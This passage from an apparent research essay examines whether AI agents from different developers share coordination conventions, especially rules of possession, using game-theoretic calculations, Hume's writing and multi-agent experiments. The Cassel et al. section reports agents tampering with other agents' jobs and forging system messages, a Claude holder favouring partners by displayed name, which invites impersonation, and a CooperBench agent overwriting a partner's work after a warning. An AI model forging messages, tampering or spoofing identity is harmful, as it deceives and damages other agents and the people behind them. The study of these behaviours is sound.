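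A separate model read the conversation and extracted the route. The score is $(a-b)/a$, where $a$ is the length of the shortest path and $b$ is the distance left from the last valid position to the goal, so a pair that reaches the goal scores 1.

Nearly all the models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone with both half-maps. The next table shows how four models, each from a different developer, did with copies of themselves and with one another. The model in each row spoke first.

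| Speaks first | With Grok 3 mini (xAI) | With Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | With Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | With GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

This is the most direct evidence here on agents from different developers, and it shows that they score no worse together than copies of the same agent do. The twelve mixed combinations average 0.74, while the four pairs of copies average 0.67. Claude Sonnet 4 accounts for most of that difference. Two copies of it sometimes kept asking each other to confirm the same move, or split up and explored separately, which the scoring program couldn't handle. Without Claude, the averages are 0.75 for mixed pairs and 0.74 for copies. By comparison, self-play agents in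 Hanabi typically lose at least half their points when paired with an agent from another training run.

Other pairings suggest that models sometimes work better with copies of themselves or with models from the same family. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.36 and 0.39 with copies of themselves, but only 0.32 or 0.28 together, depending on which model spoke first. Davidson and colleagues also note that Flash-Lite did well with Gemini 2.5 Flash but gained nothing from working with GPT-4.1. This doesn't clearly show a family advantage, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was also the better partner in general, scoring 0.76 with a copy of itself, compared with 0.55 for GPT-4.1.

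One analysis of disagreements covered 53 pairings of 13 models and accounted for the models' strength and developer. The odds of a disagreement were 40% lower when the two agents were the same model. They were 17% lower when the agents were different models from the same developer, but that reduction was small enough to be due to chance.

Even copies of the same model did not always use the same conventions. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first agent gave positions as row and then column, while the second read them as column and then row. The start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which mean the same thing either way, so neither agent noticed at first. They ended up treating a clear square as a wall. Stronger models tended to avoid this problem by explaining their coordinate system first. OpenAI's o3 typically began by saying where the numbering started and which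 number came first, then listed what it could see.

A partner often adopted the system that the first speaker used. Davidson and colleagues tested this by having o3 write only the opening message for a pair of weaker models, then replacing it with a weaker model. That one message substantially improved the pair's score. Bringing o3 in later helped less, especially after the weaker models had exchanged several messages. The first message gave both agents a system to follow, as a precedent does in a repeated game, but they could establish it within a single meeting.

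The maze suits this solution because the agents can talk without penalty and both want the same result. Two cars that meet on a narrow road may not have time for an opening message, and two agents that want the same resource have a reason to propose different rules. The researchers also decided which agent in each pair spoke first, and this could affect the score. Grok 3 mini and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.74 together when Grok began and 0.42 when GPT-4.1 mini did.

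## Would a rule of possession survive separate training?

Two agents that want the same resource could avoid a clash without talking if one of them visibly held it and both followed the same rule about holders. The one-taker game, a small illustration, shows how such a rule would fare between agents trained separately. Two agents find a resource that only one of them can use, and they decide simultaneously whether to take it. If exactly one takes it, both receive 1. If both take it, they break it and each receives −1. If neither does, it goes to waste and both receive 0. A coin toss makes one agent the holder before each game, and both can see which. The figures for this game are original calculations, not published results.

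### Two rules that work equally well

An agent can learn "holder takes" or "newcomer takes". Two agents that learned the same rule earn the full reward every time they meet. If they learned different rules, both take the resource in half of their games and neither takes it in the other half.

| First agent's rule | Second agent's rule | Reward when the first agent holds | Reward when the second agent holds | Average |
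|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder takes | Holder takes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Newcomer takes | Newcomer takes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Holder takes | Newcomer takes | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Nothing in the game favours one rule over the other, so self-play settles on one by chance, as it does with identical levers. If runs split evenly between the rules, two agents from different runs share a rule half the time and average 0.25, although each scores 1 with the partner it trained with.

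Agents could also ignore who holds the resource. If each takes it with probability $p$, the average reward is

$$2p(1-p) - p^2 = 2p - 3p^2.$$

This is highest at $p = 1/3$, where it equals 1/3. Agents without a rule would therefore do slightly better with strangers than agents with private rules. But if a share $x$ of runs learns "holder takes" and the rest learn the reverse, agents from different runs average $1 - 3x(1-x)$, which exceeds 1/3 when more than two-thirds of the runs learn the same rule.

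### When possession doesn't affect the reward

Swapping the labels "holder" and "newcomer" throughout the one-taker game changes neither the rules nor the rewards. Hu and colleagues describe such symmetries as the "payoff irrelevant" parts of a task. Other-play shuffles the labels separately for each partner, so in half of the training games both agents would see themselves as the holder or both as the newcomer. The rule "holder takes" would then average 0.25 in training, the same score that agents from evenly split runs get when they play together.

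Let $h$ be the probability that an agent takes the resource when it sees itself as the holder, and $n$ the probability when it sees itself as the newcomer. Because the partner's label is random, the training score depends only on the average $m = (h+n)/2$ and equals $2m - 3m^2$. The same formula applies to agents that ignore the cue, so the maximum is 1/3 in both cases and other-play gains nothing from possession.

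Any policy with $h + n = 2/3$ reaches that maximum. For example, an agent could take the resource a third of the time in each role, or two-thirds of the time as holder and never as newcomer. Two agents that take only as holders would score 2/3 together, but either would average 0 with an agent that takes only as newcomer. Treutlein and colleagues found that ties like this can ruin coordination in the repeated lever game. They do less harm here, because the average over many pairs of independent runs can't fall below 1/3.

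The calculation assumes that agents behave the same way in either seat. Otherwise a pair could learn that the agent in the first seat always takes the resource. That would score 1 in training, but another run could just as easily favour the second seat. Hu and colleagues' version of other-play shuffles actions and observations but not seats. Treutlein and colleagues also shuffle the seats, and show that the best policy may then need random choices. In the one-taker game, for example, an agent that never randomises scores at most 5/16 (about 0.31) under this shuffling, while one that takes the resource a third of the time scores 1/3.

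High-entropy training, which gives agents a large bonus for randomness, would do worse. These agents would lean towards leaving the resource, because with a partner that takes it half the time, taking it earns 0 on average and leaving it earns 0.5. If they then always chose their most probable action, as Forkel and colleagues' agents do after training, both would leave the resource and score 0.

Off-belief learning could produce a common rule, but only if developers agreed on which agent chooses first. Suppose the holder chooses first and the newcomer cannot see the choice. The newcomer assumes that the holder acted at random, so it leaves the resource. The holder expects this and takes the resource. Agents in every run would learn "holder takes". If the newcomer chose first, they would learn the opposite, so the developers' choice of order would determine the rule.

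### A small cost or gain from changing hands

Possession often affects the reward. An agent that hands over a half-finished job may lose some of its work. Suppose the agents lose a small amount $c$ whenever the newcomer alone takes the resource. "Holder takes" still earns 1 with a partner that shares the rule, while "newcomer takes" earns $1-c$. Swapping the labels now changes the rewards, so the swap is no longer a symmetry and other-play no longer shuffles them. The best policy is to let the holder take the resource, however small $c$ is.

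A small gain from a transfer has the opposite effect. For example, the holder may have finished with a tool that the newcomer needs. If the agents earn a little more when the newcomer takes it, the best rule is "newcomer takes". The theory therefore supports respect for possession only in tasks where a transfer causes a net loss.

Even then, training may not find the better rule. Without the shuffling, other-play treats possession just as self-play does, and the average reward is

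$$J = h + (1-c)n - (3-c)hn.$$

If $c$ is less than 1, neither convention can improve through a small change in $h$ or $n$. An algorithm that follows the exact slope ends at "newcomer takes", the worse rule, if $n$ starts more than $c/(3-c)$ above $h$. That margin is only 0.034 when $c$ is 0.1. If $h$ and $n$ are each equally likely to start anywhere between 0 and 1, about 47% of runs will learn the worse rule when $c$ is 0.1, and 32% when $c$ is 0.5. Agents that start closer to indifferent would respond more reliably to a small $c$, but noise in training could still push some of them to the worse rule.

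A developer can detect this mistake because a run that learned the worse rule has a lower self-play score. The developer could therefore train several runs and keep the best. With a cost of 0.1 and the same random starts, the chance that all five runs learn "newcomer takes" is about 2%. Two developers who did this would probably arrive at the same rule without discussing it, provided the cost had the same sign in both training environments.

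### Who counts as the holder?

Agents that share a rule can still clash if they disagree about the facts, as apparently happened with the two butterflies that had each held the same hilltop. Suppose two developers both train their agents on "holder takes" but define the holder differently. At a charging point, one might count the vehicle that reserved it and the other the vehicle already plugged in. Let $d$ be the share of encounters in which the two definitions disagree. Either each agent then sees itself as the holder and both take the resource, or each sees the other as the holder and neither does. If these cases are equally common, a disagreement averages −0.5, and the overall average is

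$$(1-d) \times 1 + d \times (-0.5) = 1 - 1.5d.$$

Disagreement in a tenth of encounters lowers the average to 0.85. If the agents disagree in four-ninths of encounters, they do no better than if they had ignored possession. If each developer's definition tends to favour its own agents, most disagreements will be double claims, which lower the average more than other disagreements. If every disagreement is a double claim, the average is $1-2d$, and the agents lose any advantage over having no rule once they disagree in a third of encounters.

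A developer who tested agents from different training runs against each other would miss this problem if all the agents received the cue from the same code.

Possession has long been difficult to define. In *Of the rules, which determine property*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume observed that we possess a thing when we touch it or are in a position to use, move or destroy it. This power is a matter of degree, because something may always interrupt us. The hunter possesses a wild boar caught in a snare if it cannot escape, but Hume saw no exact point at which escape goes from improbable to impossible.

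People's judgements also depend on the object. A hunter who has chased a hare to exhaustion will feel wronged if another person seizes it, but someone reaching for an apple has no such complaint when a quicker person picks it first. Hume argues that the hunter's effort made the hare stay still and so ties it to the hunter, whereas an apple stays still without anyone's effort.

Hume's hardest case is a story about two Greek colonies that each sent a messenger to claim a deserted city. The messengers raced for it, and the slower one threw his spear into the gates before the other could reach them. Hume thought it impossible to decide which colony owned the city, because touching the gates and piercing them with a spear both connect a messenger to the city, and he found no standard for ranking the two connections.

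A rule of possession could also favour either the current holder or the first one. Hume thought that people founding a society would naturally let everyone keep what they already had, but that following this rule for ever would reward theft and prevent the return of stolen goods. Established societies therefore turn to other grounds, including first possession, long possession and inheritance. An agent that recognises the first holder and one that recognises the current holder would agree about who should have a resource until someone took it from its owner.

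### When each agent wants the prize

Neither agent in the one-taker game minds who gets the resource, but contestants in the Hawk-Dove game keep their own winnings. Other-play's guarantee does not apply to Hawk-Dove because it covers only designers who want the same outcome. A Bourgeois agent and a paradoxical one fight in half of their meetings and both yield in the other half, so each averages $(2V-C)/4$, where $V$ is the value of the prize and $C$ is the cost of an injury.

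Counting fights makes the comparison with other cases easier. One contestant gets the prize at every meeting, so the average payoff is $V/2$ minus $C/2$ times the share of meetings that end in a fight. The last column of the table again uses $V = 4$ and $C = 12$.

| Population | Share of meetings with a fight | Average payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares one convention | 0 | $V/2$ | 2 |
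| No convention (mixed equilibrium) | $V^2/C^2$ | $V/2 - V^2/(2C)$ | 1.33 |
| Even mix of private conventions | 1/4 | $V/2 - C/8$ | 0.5 |
| Bourgeois against paradoxical only | 1/2 | $V/2 - C/4$ | −1 |

An even mix of private conventions leads to more fights than having no convention when the injury cost $C$ is more than twice $V$. If $C$ is less than twice $V$, contestants without a convention fight so often that even mismatched conventions reduce fighting.

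When $C$ is more than twice $V$, an individual agent in the mix also has reason to abandon its rule. Its opponent will fight half the time whether the agent is the holder or the newcomer, so the cue doesn't help it predict a fight. In the example, an agent that always yields averages 1, twice what it would earn by following either convention. The balance between the rules is also fragile, because if the agents keep learning from these mixed encounters, the more common rule earns more and should spread.

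If a developer pools the two contestants' payoffs, as in most studies of zero-shot coordination, a fight gives the pair $V - C$ and every other outcome gives it $V$. An agent that always yields then secures $V$ for the pair whatever its partner does, so the pair needs no convention. This is because two contestants that both yield in the Hawk-Dove game still share the full value of the prize, whereas in the one-taker game they waste it.

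Self-play could still learn a rule of possession with pooled payoffs, even though none is needed. If holders fight with probability $h$ and newcomers with probability $n$, the pair's average reward is $V - Chn$. Learning stops once either probability reaches zero, so one run could end with holders that sometimes fight and another with newcomers that do. A holder from the first run would then occasionally fight a newcomer from the second, although agents from the same run never fight each other. Other-play would remove this risk by making both probabilities fall to zero.

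### Why do holders usually win?

The Hawk-Dove calculations favor neither respect for possession nor its reverse. Respect for possession is common, however, and *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* describes the reverse rule as almost nonexistent in nature. Whatever causes this difference could also lead separately trained agents to the same rule, but only if it applies to them.

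Hume thought that public benefit could explain why people want stable property, but not why a particular person should own a particular thing, because people are too biased to judge who would make the best use of it. He thought they would settle on the present holder partly because people grow attached to what they have had for a long time. He also thought that when two things are already connected, people tend to imagine a further connection between them. Possession already links a person to an object, so people find it natural to add ownership.

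Hume illustrated this habit of mind with a German, a Frenchman and a Spaniard quarrelling over three bottles of wine, a Rhenish, a Burgundy and a port. An umpire who wanted to seem fair would give each man the wine of his own country. Hume suspected that imagination does more than usefulness to determine the rules of property, though he left the choice to the reader. Schlicht (1995), in *Hume's Counterpoint*, treats these as two separate arguments, one about advantage and one about psychology.

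Robert Sugden turned the psychological side into a criticism of game theory. Collins, in *Spontaneous order*, quotes his complaint that the classical theory makes us "throw away the information that players need". Sugden argued that people must rely on "some shared notion of prominence" to coordinate. English drivers steer left because each has seen others do so and can assume that the others have seen it too. The strict version of zero-shot coordination deliberately removes this kind of shared background, so Sugden's argument gives no reason to expect possession to stand out to agents trained that way.

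Sugden's explanation seems to fit people. *Possession is nine tenths of the law (2020)* reports a laboratory experiment in which people played the Hawk-Dove game and the experimenters varied how one player came to possess the prize. When possession helped the players coordinate, they always followed the Bourgeois rule, and they coordinated best when the holder had earned the prize. These players had spent their lives among people who respect possession, so the result is weak evidence about how agents that have learned only from one another would behave. But an agent trained on human writing might also come to expect others to respect possession.

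The second explanation is that holding a thing changes the payoffs. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* argues that the symmetric game cannot explain why the reverse rule is so rare. A model needs another difference, such as owners valuing the property more, being harder to dislodge or becoming attached to it. Yee expects owners to know their property better, which would make it more valuable to them and easier to defend.

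Small advantages can also grow. *Punish the thief* (Hinsch and Komdeur, 2017) presents a model in which owners differ in how willing they are to defend their property, and would-be thieves can tell. Cautious thieves avoid the fiercest owners, which makes fierceness more worthwhile, and this in turn favours caution. This feedback can preserve ownership even when defence does little or nothing to stop theft directly.

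Payoff differences are probably the better explanation of why animals respect possession, and they could lead artificial agents to a rule of possession without any shared culture. But they favour the holder only where holding is an advantage. Agents that two developers train on different tasks could each learn the best rule for their own task and still disagree.

A third line of work suggests that the way agents meet can also select a rule. In simulations by Foley and colleagues where agents learned whom to visit, the paradoxical rule often spread from a single yielding host that had become a hub for aggressive visitors. If the hub then found another yielding host, it learned to be aggressive there while still yielding at home, which is the paradoxical rule. The rest of the population soon learned it too. This pattern appeared in populations of 20 to 2,000 agents.

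The model assumes that a host that yields keeps its territory or can easily find another. Foley and colleagues say that severe scarcity might change the result, because losing a territory could then mean death or no chance to breed. Agents that share plentiful computing resources might resemble the hosts and visitors in the model, but agents competing for the only charging point within reach would not. A developer whose agents choose their partners could end up with a different rule from one whose agents are paired at random.

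Partner choice also affects whether a convention lasts when some agents are stronger than others. *Avoiding the bullies* presents another Hawk-Dove model, in which higher-ranking individuals receive an extra reward when two aggressive players meet. With random pairing, the convention survives a substantial advantage but collapses if it is large enough. When individuals choose their partners, they isolate the bullies, and the convention survives however large the advantage is.

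### Learning a convention against one's own preference

Holders and newcomers want different outcomes, so one side always has to accept the less attractive role. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) studied whether learning agents can settle such conflicts without reasoning about one another. They put 24 agents in a field of 685 berry plants in five colours. In most experiments, an agent earned 2 points for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 point for any other. The agents could replant unripe berries in a new colour, and berries ripened faster when more plants shared their colour. All the agents therefore benefited if one colour took over, but they preferred different colours.

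Each agent had its own neural network and learned only from its own rewards. In one long experiment, 11 agents preferred red, and three groups of five, four and four preferred other colours. At first, each group planted its own colour. The blue group and later the yellow group then began planting red, which gave them less per berry but more berries to eat. When the field started out entirely yellow, the agents didn't establish red as the convention even if all 24 preferred it.

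With four equal groups, making one colour brighter than the rest made it the common choice. Köster and colleagues attribute this to the way the agents' image-processing networks add up visual input. A bright colour works somewhat like a focal point, although the agents have no shared culture. The same could happen with possession if an agent's observations mark the holder more prominently than the newcomer. Separate runs with the same kind of network and the same display might then lean towards the same rule, while a different display might produce a different lean or none.

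These agents learned together in one population, so the experiment shows how a group forms a convention, but not whether separate groups would form the same one. It also suggests that such agents would be slow to change their rule when they met a stranger. Köster and colleagues trained 12 networks and drew 24 players from them at random for each game, so the most popular colour varied between games. The agents could have scored more by recognising the majority and switching to its colour, but they didn't learn to do so. An agent that had learned "holder takes" in this way would probably keep taking the resource, even after several clashes with a partner that followed the opposite rule. These agents acted from habit, and an agent that can plan ahead might adjust sooner.

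## Would developers' agents share one rule of possession?

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether different developers' agents share a rule of possession. A direct test would pair agents from two developers, with one visibly holding a resource the other could seize, and count how often both take it and how often neither does. Existing evidence covers only parts of such an encounter, but it suggests several ways developers' agents could come to share a rule or fail to.

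### When the newcomer can only ask

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, come closest to a direct test. They paired five language models, each from a different developer, in every combination, including each model with a copy of itself. One agent began with all of a resource, and the other had work to do but no means of doing it. Each agent knew which model the other was.

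In one setting, the agents shared two graphics processors (GPUs). The holder's six jobs, of about 18 minutes each, filled both until the deadline. The newcomer had six jobs of about 3 minutes each, so giving up one of the holder's jobs would have freed about enough time for all of them. In another setting, the holder had just enough capacity on a shared test runner to clear its own backlog, and a quarter of that capacity would have cleared the newcomer's. In the third, the holder controlled a department's purchasing budget. Giving the newcomer \$1,987 would have left the holder unable to buy at least one of its six items but would have paid for all eight of the newcomer's.

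| Holder | GPU jobs given up (%) | Test-runner sessions with a gift (%) | Purchasing sessions with a gift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.7 | 36 | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.0 | 95 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.4 | 86 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 33.9 | 88 | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.5 | 98 | 4 |
| *Average* | *21.9* | *80.6* | *11.9* |

None of the five models followed one rule throughout. GPT-5.5 almost always shared its test-runner capacity and almost never shared its budget. Of the five, Claude shared test-runner capacity least often and budget most often. The instructions may explain much of this variation. Purchasing agents had to complete their assigned task and were warned that they couldn't spend money they had given away, while test-runner agents only had to do what the situation called for. Agents from two developers could therefore treat possession differently only because their users had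 worded the job differently.

Whether the other agent came from the same developer made little difference on average. Holders gave up 16.3% of their GPU jobs to a copy of themselves and 23.3% to other models. The rates were 83.0% and 80.0% for the test runner, and 13.5% and 11.5% for purchasing. All three differences could be due to chance.

These figures cover only how holders behaved, which is half of a rule of possession. Newcomers usually asked for a share but couldn't take one, because the scheduler in the GPU setting protected the holder's jobs and the other two settings gave them no way to seize anything. Some tried anyway. In the GPU setting, Gemini tampered or tried to tamper with its own jobs or the other agent's in 61% of its sessions as newcomer, while no other model did so in more than 11%. Gemini newcomers also sent all ten of the forged system messages that told holders to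 cancel their jobs.

Giving also made the pair more productive, since the two desks could buy 13 of their 14 items if the purchasing holder gave up its money but bought only 6 if it kept it. A holder that gives under these conditions might still keep something that both agents value equally. Holders kept the budget in 88% of sessions even though the department got seven fewer items as a result, which is perhaps more informative.

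Differences between developers may be larger when agents can use force. Cassel and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation by Masumori and Ikegami in which agents could share or attack when resources were scarce. Claude models mostly shared, while GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and the Gemini 2.5 models in 50%. Those models are now old, and the figures cover only the default prompt.

### Agreement learned from common text

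Models trained on similar human writing may have learned similar ideas about ownership. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) presented 42 property disputes to 108 people in China and 24 versions of language models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each respondent divided 100 points among the claimants according to how strongly the object belonged to each.

To compare two answers, Xiao and colleagues turn the points into shares, $p_k$ and $q_k$ for claimant $k$, and calculate the part that would have to move to make the answers equal:

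$$d(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|.$$

Similarity is $1-d$, averaged over the scenarios. For example, a 70–30 split and a 50–50 split have a similarity of 0.8. Xiao and colleagues also classified the answers to each scenario as clustered around a shared judgement, divided into rival groups or scattered.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between two respondents | 0.70 | 0.83 |
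| Scenarios with a shared judgement | 18 | 28 |
| Scenarios with rival groups | 14 | 5 |
| Scenarios with scattered answers | 10 | 9 |

The agreement holds across developers. The 24 versions come from ten developers, and only 25 of the 276 possible pairs are from the same developer. Even if those 25 pairs had agreed perfectly, the average similarity between models from different developers would still be 0.81. This is the best evidence that different developers' agents might have similar ideas of property when they first meet.

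Two agents can have a high similarity score and still favour different owners for an object. For example, an agent that splits the points 55–45 between two claimants and one that splits them 45–55 have a similarity of 0.9. This matters because the models tended to compromise. By Xiao and colleagues' measure, the typical model answer was about as even as a 76–24 split between two claimants, and the typical human answer about as even as an 89–11 split. Only one agent can use a charging point at a time, so an agent must turn a divided judgement into a decision to take it or leave it.

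Some of the disagreements also concern possession itself. In one scenario, a person digs a piece of amber out of the sand on a public beach, but a wave carries it away before they can pick it up. Someone else finds it nearby and keeps it. People typically gave the finder all 100 points. The models formed two groups, one giving the finder about 40 points and the other about 70, so they disagreed about who had the better claim. They also split into two groups over a lost dog that a stranger had cared for over several years, with one group giving the original owner about 40 points and the other about 65. In both cases, one person has an earlier claim and another has present possession, and the rule "the holder keeps it" doesn't settle which should count.

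Models can also agree with one another while disagreeing with people. In another scenario, someone inherits a remote cottage, and a stranger who believes it abandoned moves in and maintains it for many years. People typically gave the heir 89 points, while the models gave the heir about 45, slightly favouring the person living there. Two companies' agents might settle such a dispute smoothly in a way their users would reject.

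Agents that agree about ownership may not act on that agreement. Xiao and colleagues asked models to judge other people's disputes and leave open whether the answers would guide behaviour. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that work on the same software, includes a case in which one agent overwrote its partner's work after a warning. A warning may therefore not be enough, though a single case can't show how often this happens. Cassel and colleagues tested three of the same models as Xiao and colleagues. When holding test-runner capacity, Claude Opus 4.8 gave some away in 36% of sessions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 86% and Kimi K3 in 98%. The models generally agreed about who owns what, but evidently differed over whether an owner should share.

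### Conventions that spread through contact

Agents that meet repeatedly might develop a common rule even if they begin with different ones. Researchers study this process with the naming game. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes a minimal version in which two randomly chosen agents meet, and one says a word it knows, or invents one if it knows none. If the listener already knows the word, both agents forget every other word. Otherwise, the listener learns it.

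Suppose the words are "holder" and "newcomer", each naming who takes the resource. An agent that knows only "holder" says it to one that knows both. The listener recognises it and forgets "newcomer", so both now follow the same rule. Through many such meetings, a whole population can settle on one rule, even though each agent sees only its own encounters.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025) that groups of language models develop common names through local encounters, and that these groups have tipping points like those of human groups. Barrie and Törnberg objected the same year that the results would look the same if the models were reproducing experiments from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues defended the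 rule for dropping words as a standard part of the game. They explained that they were studying how pairs that have settled on different names can still produce agreement across the population, not how one pair comes to agree.

This dispute matters more for the study of human society than for the question of possession. If models repeat their training text, models trained on the same text may well repeat the same rule, so recall would be another way for developers' agents to agree. This would work only if the recalled text favoured a particular rule, because an agent can't work out which name to say just from recalling how a naming game usually ends.

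In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested how much of the agreement exists before the agents meet. He ran the game with twelve open-weight models. Each population had 24 copies of one model, and each copy chose from ten names and remembered its last five meetings. He considered a convention established once 95% of the last 50 meetings had produced a match.

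Ten of the twelve models formed conventions, six of them within 50 meetings, the fewest the test could detect. Bin Tareaf had detailed records for five of those six, and in these the agents matched in every one of the first 20 meetings, always on the first name in the list. All the agents had seen the names in the same order, so they could match without negotiating. When each agent saw its own random order, the same five models needed 75 to 129 meetings to form a convention, still far fewer than the median of 2,076 for simple programs playing the classic game.

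So the models already shared a preference for certain names, but they needed to negotiate to act on it, which the fixed list had hidden. A model's ability to identify the experiment when asked did not predict its behavior, which is some evidence against simple recall. Models might also start with a shared preference for one possession rule, because "the holder keeps it" is presumably far more common in human writing than its reverse. The naming game can't confirm this, because its names have no such history in human writing.

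Independent developers are unlikely to write identical prompts, and small differences between prompts could still keep their agents from sharing a rule. When Bin Tareaf put Phi-3's description of itself in a table instead of a sentence, the share of runs that formed a convention fell from 90% to zero. Llama 3.1 never formed one under the standard prompt but always did when told to be self-interested.

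#### Overturning an established rule

Contact with other agents can also replace a convention. Bin Tareaf took populations that had already settled on one name and added committed agents, which always proposed the same alternative name. The table shows the smallest tested share of committed agents that overturned the old convention in at least half of the runs.

| Committed share needed | Models |
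|---|---|
| 20% | Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-14B |
| 30% | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B |
| 40% | Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3 mini |
| More than 40% | Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B |

In an earlier experiment with people, the switch came between 21% and 25%. The models' thresholds vary widely, even within Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and don't rise or fall steadily with model size.

If deployed agents behaved similarly, a developer whose agents never changed their rule could impose it without supplying most of the agents. A committed share of 30% would have been enough to convert a population of Qwen3-8B but not one of Qwen3-14B. If two developers' agents kept to conflicting rules, the clashes between them could continue.

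These results may not carry over to a market with several developers. Bin Tareaf built each population from a single model. *Indirect tipping* (2026) did too, although it used models from Alibaba, Microsoft, Meta and DeepSeek. No experiment of this kind appears to have mixed models from different developers in one population. Also, contact with other agents changes an agent's rule only if it remembers earlier meetings. An agent that starts each job without that memory would use the same rule in every encounter, however often that rule had failed.

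### Rules enforced by a shared platform

Agents don't need to share a convention if their shared environment allocates resources by a fixed rule. In Cassel and colleagues' GPU experiment, the scheduler ran jobs in the order agents submitted them and prevented either agent from changing the other's jobs. All 153 attempts to interfere with another agent's jobs failed. One Claude holder appealed to the rule of submission order, reasoning that "the scheduler assigned things fairly based on submission order".

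Such a rule still leaves gaps. The scheduler stopped agents from cancelling each other's work but didn't stop them from altering what their own jobs did. First-come, first-served also gives agents a reason to reserve more than they need, since they keep whatever they claim early. A workable rule has to define what counts as holding a resource, how long a claim lasts and when an agent must release it.

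Whether anyone can impose such a rule depends on who controls the setting. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three levels of common governance:

- one organisation governs all the agents;
- several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules;
- agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

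A company can impose a possession rule on its own agents. A marketplace can require agents from several developers to follow one as a condition of entry, so they would share a rule there without having learned it. On the open internet, agents may meet without an agreed rule, so they would have to rely on what they learned in training or what they could agree on when they met.

A common communication protocol can help agents reach a settlement, but it does not decide whose claim prevails. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) gives agents from different makers a standard way to communicate, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects them to tools and data. The agents in Cassel and colleagues' settings already had a working message channel, which carried requests, calculations, refusals and Gemini's forged messages. The outcome still depended on what the holder was willing to give and what the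 system let the newcomer do.

### Training can make a rule private

Developers can also change how their agents treat possession, sometimes by accident. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, ran 1,049 games among 15 agents. The holder had \$100 and was told to prioritize keeping it, though it could give money away if that seemed reasonable. The other agent asked for money for a good cause and was not allowed to threaten or deceive.

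Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in the amount given, while which agent asked for it explained only 2%. Without the three holders that almost never gave anything and the two models the researchers had trained, the figures were 22% and 4%. All the holders received the same instructions, so the differences between them must have come largely from the models.

Sadab and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant always tried to persuade someone else. The conversations contained almost no examples of refusing a request, and after training the model gave away 83.5% of its money as a holder, up from 12.4%. Training a different small model to imitate two holders that never lost cut its losses from 94.8% to 1.0%.

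A company building a sales assistant could therefore unintentionally make it an agent that gives up what it holds. Its agents would then differ from a competitor's, even if both companies had started from the same model. The largest changes, though, occurred in small models, in a persuasion game where nobody could seize the money. A larger model, or one that faced a rival instead of a request for charity, might change less.

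Reinforcement learning among a developer's own agents could create private rules, as earlier sections described for self-play, but agents built on language models would not start out neutral. In the one-taker game, if a transfer reduces no one's payoff, training strengthens whichever rule the agents slightly favour at the start. For example, agents that begin by taking the resource 52% of the time as holders and 48% as newcomers end at "holder takes" if the algorithm follows the exact slope. If every developer's model has picked up a slight preference for holders from human writing, separate training could strengthen that preference in each developer's agents and produce a common rule.

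The same process could also widen a disagreement. Suppose one developer's model slightly favours the person who uncovered the amber, and another's slightly favours the person who later picked it up. If each developer trains its agents only with one another on such disputes, these small preferences could become opposite rules. Noise in real training could also reverse a small initial preference, so two developers might end up with different rules even if their models started with the same preference.

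#### A rule that depends on the partner's name

An agent may also treat its own developer's models differently from everyone else's. Claude Opus 4.8 gave test-runner capacity to another Claude in 75% of sessions but to other models in 26%. For the purchasing budget, the rates were 45% and 21%.

Cassel and colleagues varied the newcomer's actual model and its displayed name separately in the purchasing setting to find out what Claude was responding to. Claude gave money in 55% of sessions when the displayed name was Claude Opus 4.8 and in 21% when it was GPT-5.5. The actual model made almost no difference (37% for Claude and 39% for GPT-5.5). When the team repeated the test-runner experiment with two Claudes, the holder cited its partner's identity as an influence in 14 of 40 sessions, and in all 14 it chose to give. One holder reasoned that "both parties are effectively me".

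The lever games don't capture this kind of private rule, in which an agent recognises strangers and treats them less generously, rather than misunderstanding them. Among the five models, only Claude clearly favoured its own kind when sharing resources. Grok gave less to other Groks, but Grok newcomers also asked less often, so that result is hard to interpret.

A rule based on names is also easy to exploit if agents can choose their own names. A newcomer could call itself Claude to get better treatment from Claude holders, and in Cassel and colleagues' test the name alone was enough to get it. Reid and colleagues include standards for agent identity in the missing infrastructure that safer interaction depends on. Reliable identification would stop this impersonation, but it would also make it easier for agents to favour their own developer's models.

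### Who gains from respect for possession?

Even developers that understand each other's rules may not want the same one, because a rule of possession favours whoever already holds more, and its reverse favours whoever holds less. The Hawk-Dove game shows how this could divide two developers. The figures below are original calculations using the same values as before, a prize worth 4 and an injury worth −12. Suppose that developer A's agent is the holder in three-quarters of its meetings with developer B's agent.

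| A's rule | B's rule | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder takes | Holder takes | 3 | 1 |
| Newcomer takes | Newcomer takes | 1 | 3 |
| Holder takes | Newcomer takes | −2.5 | −2.5 |
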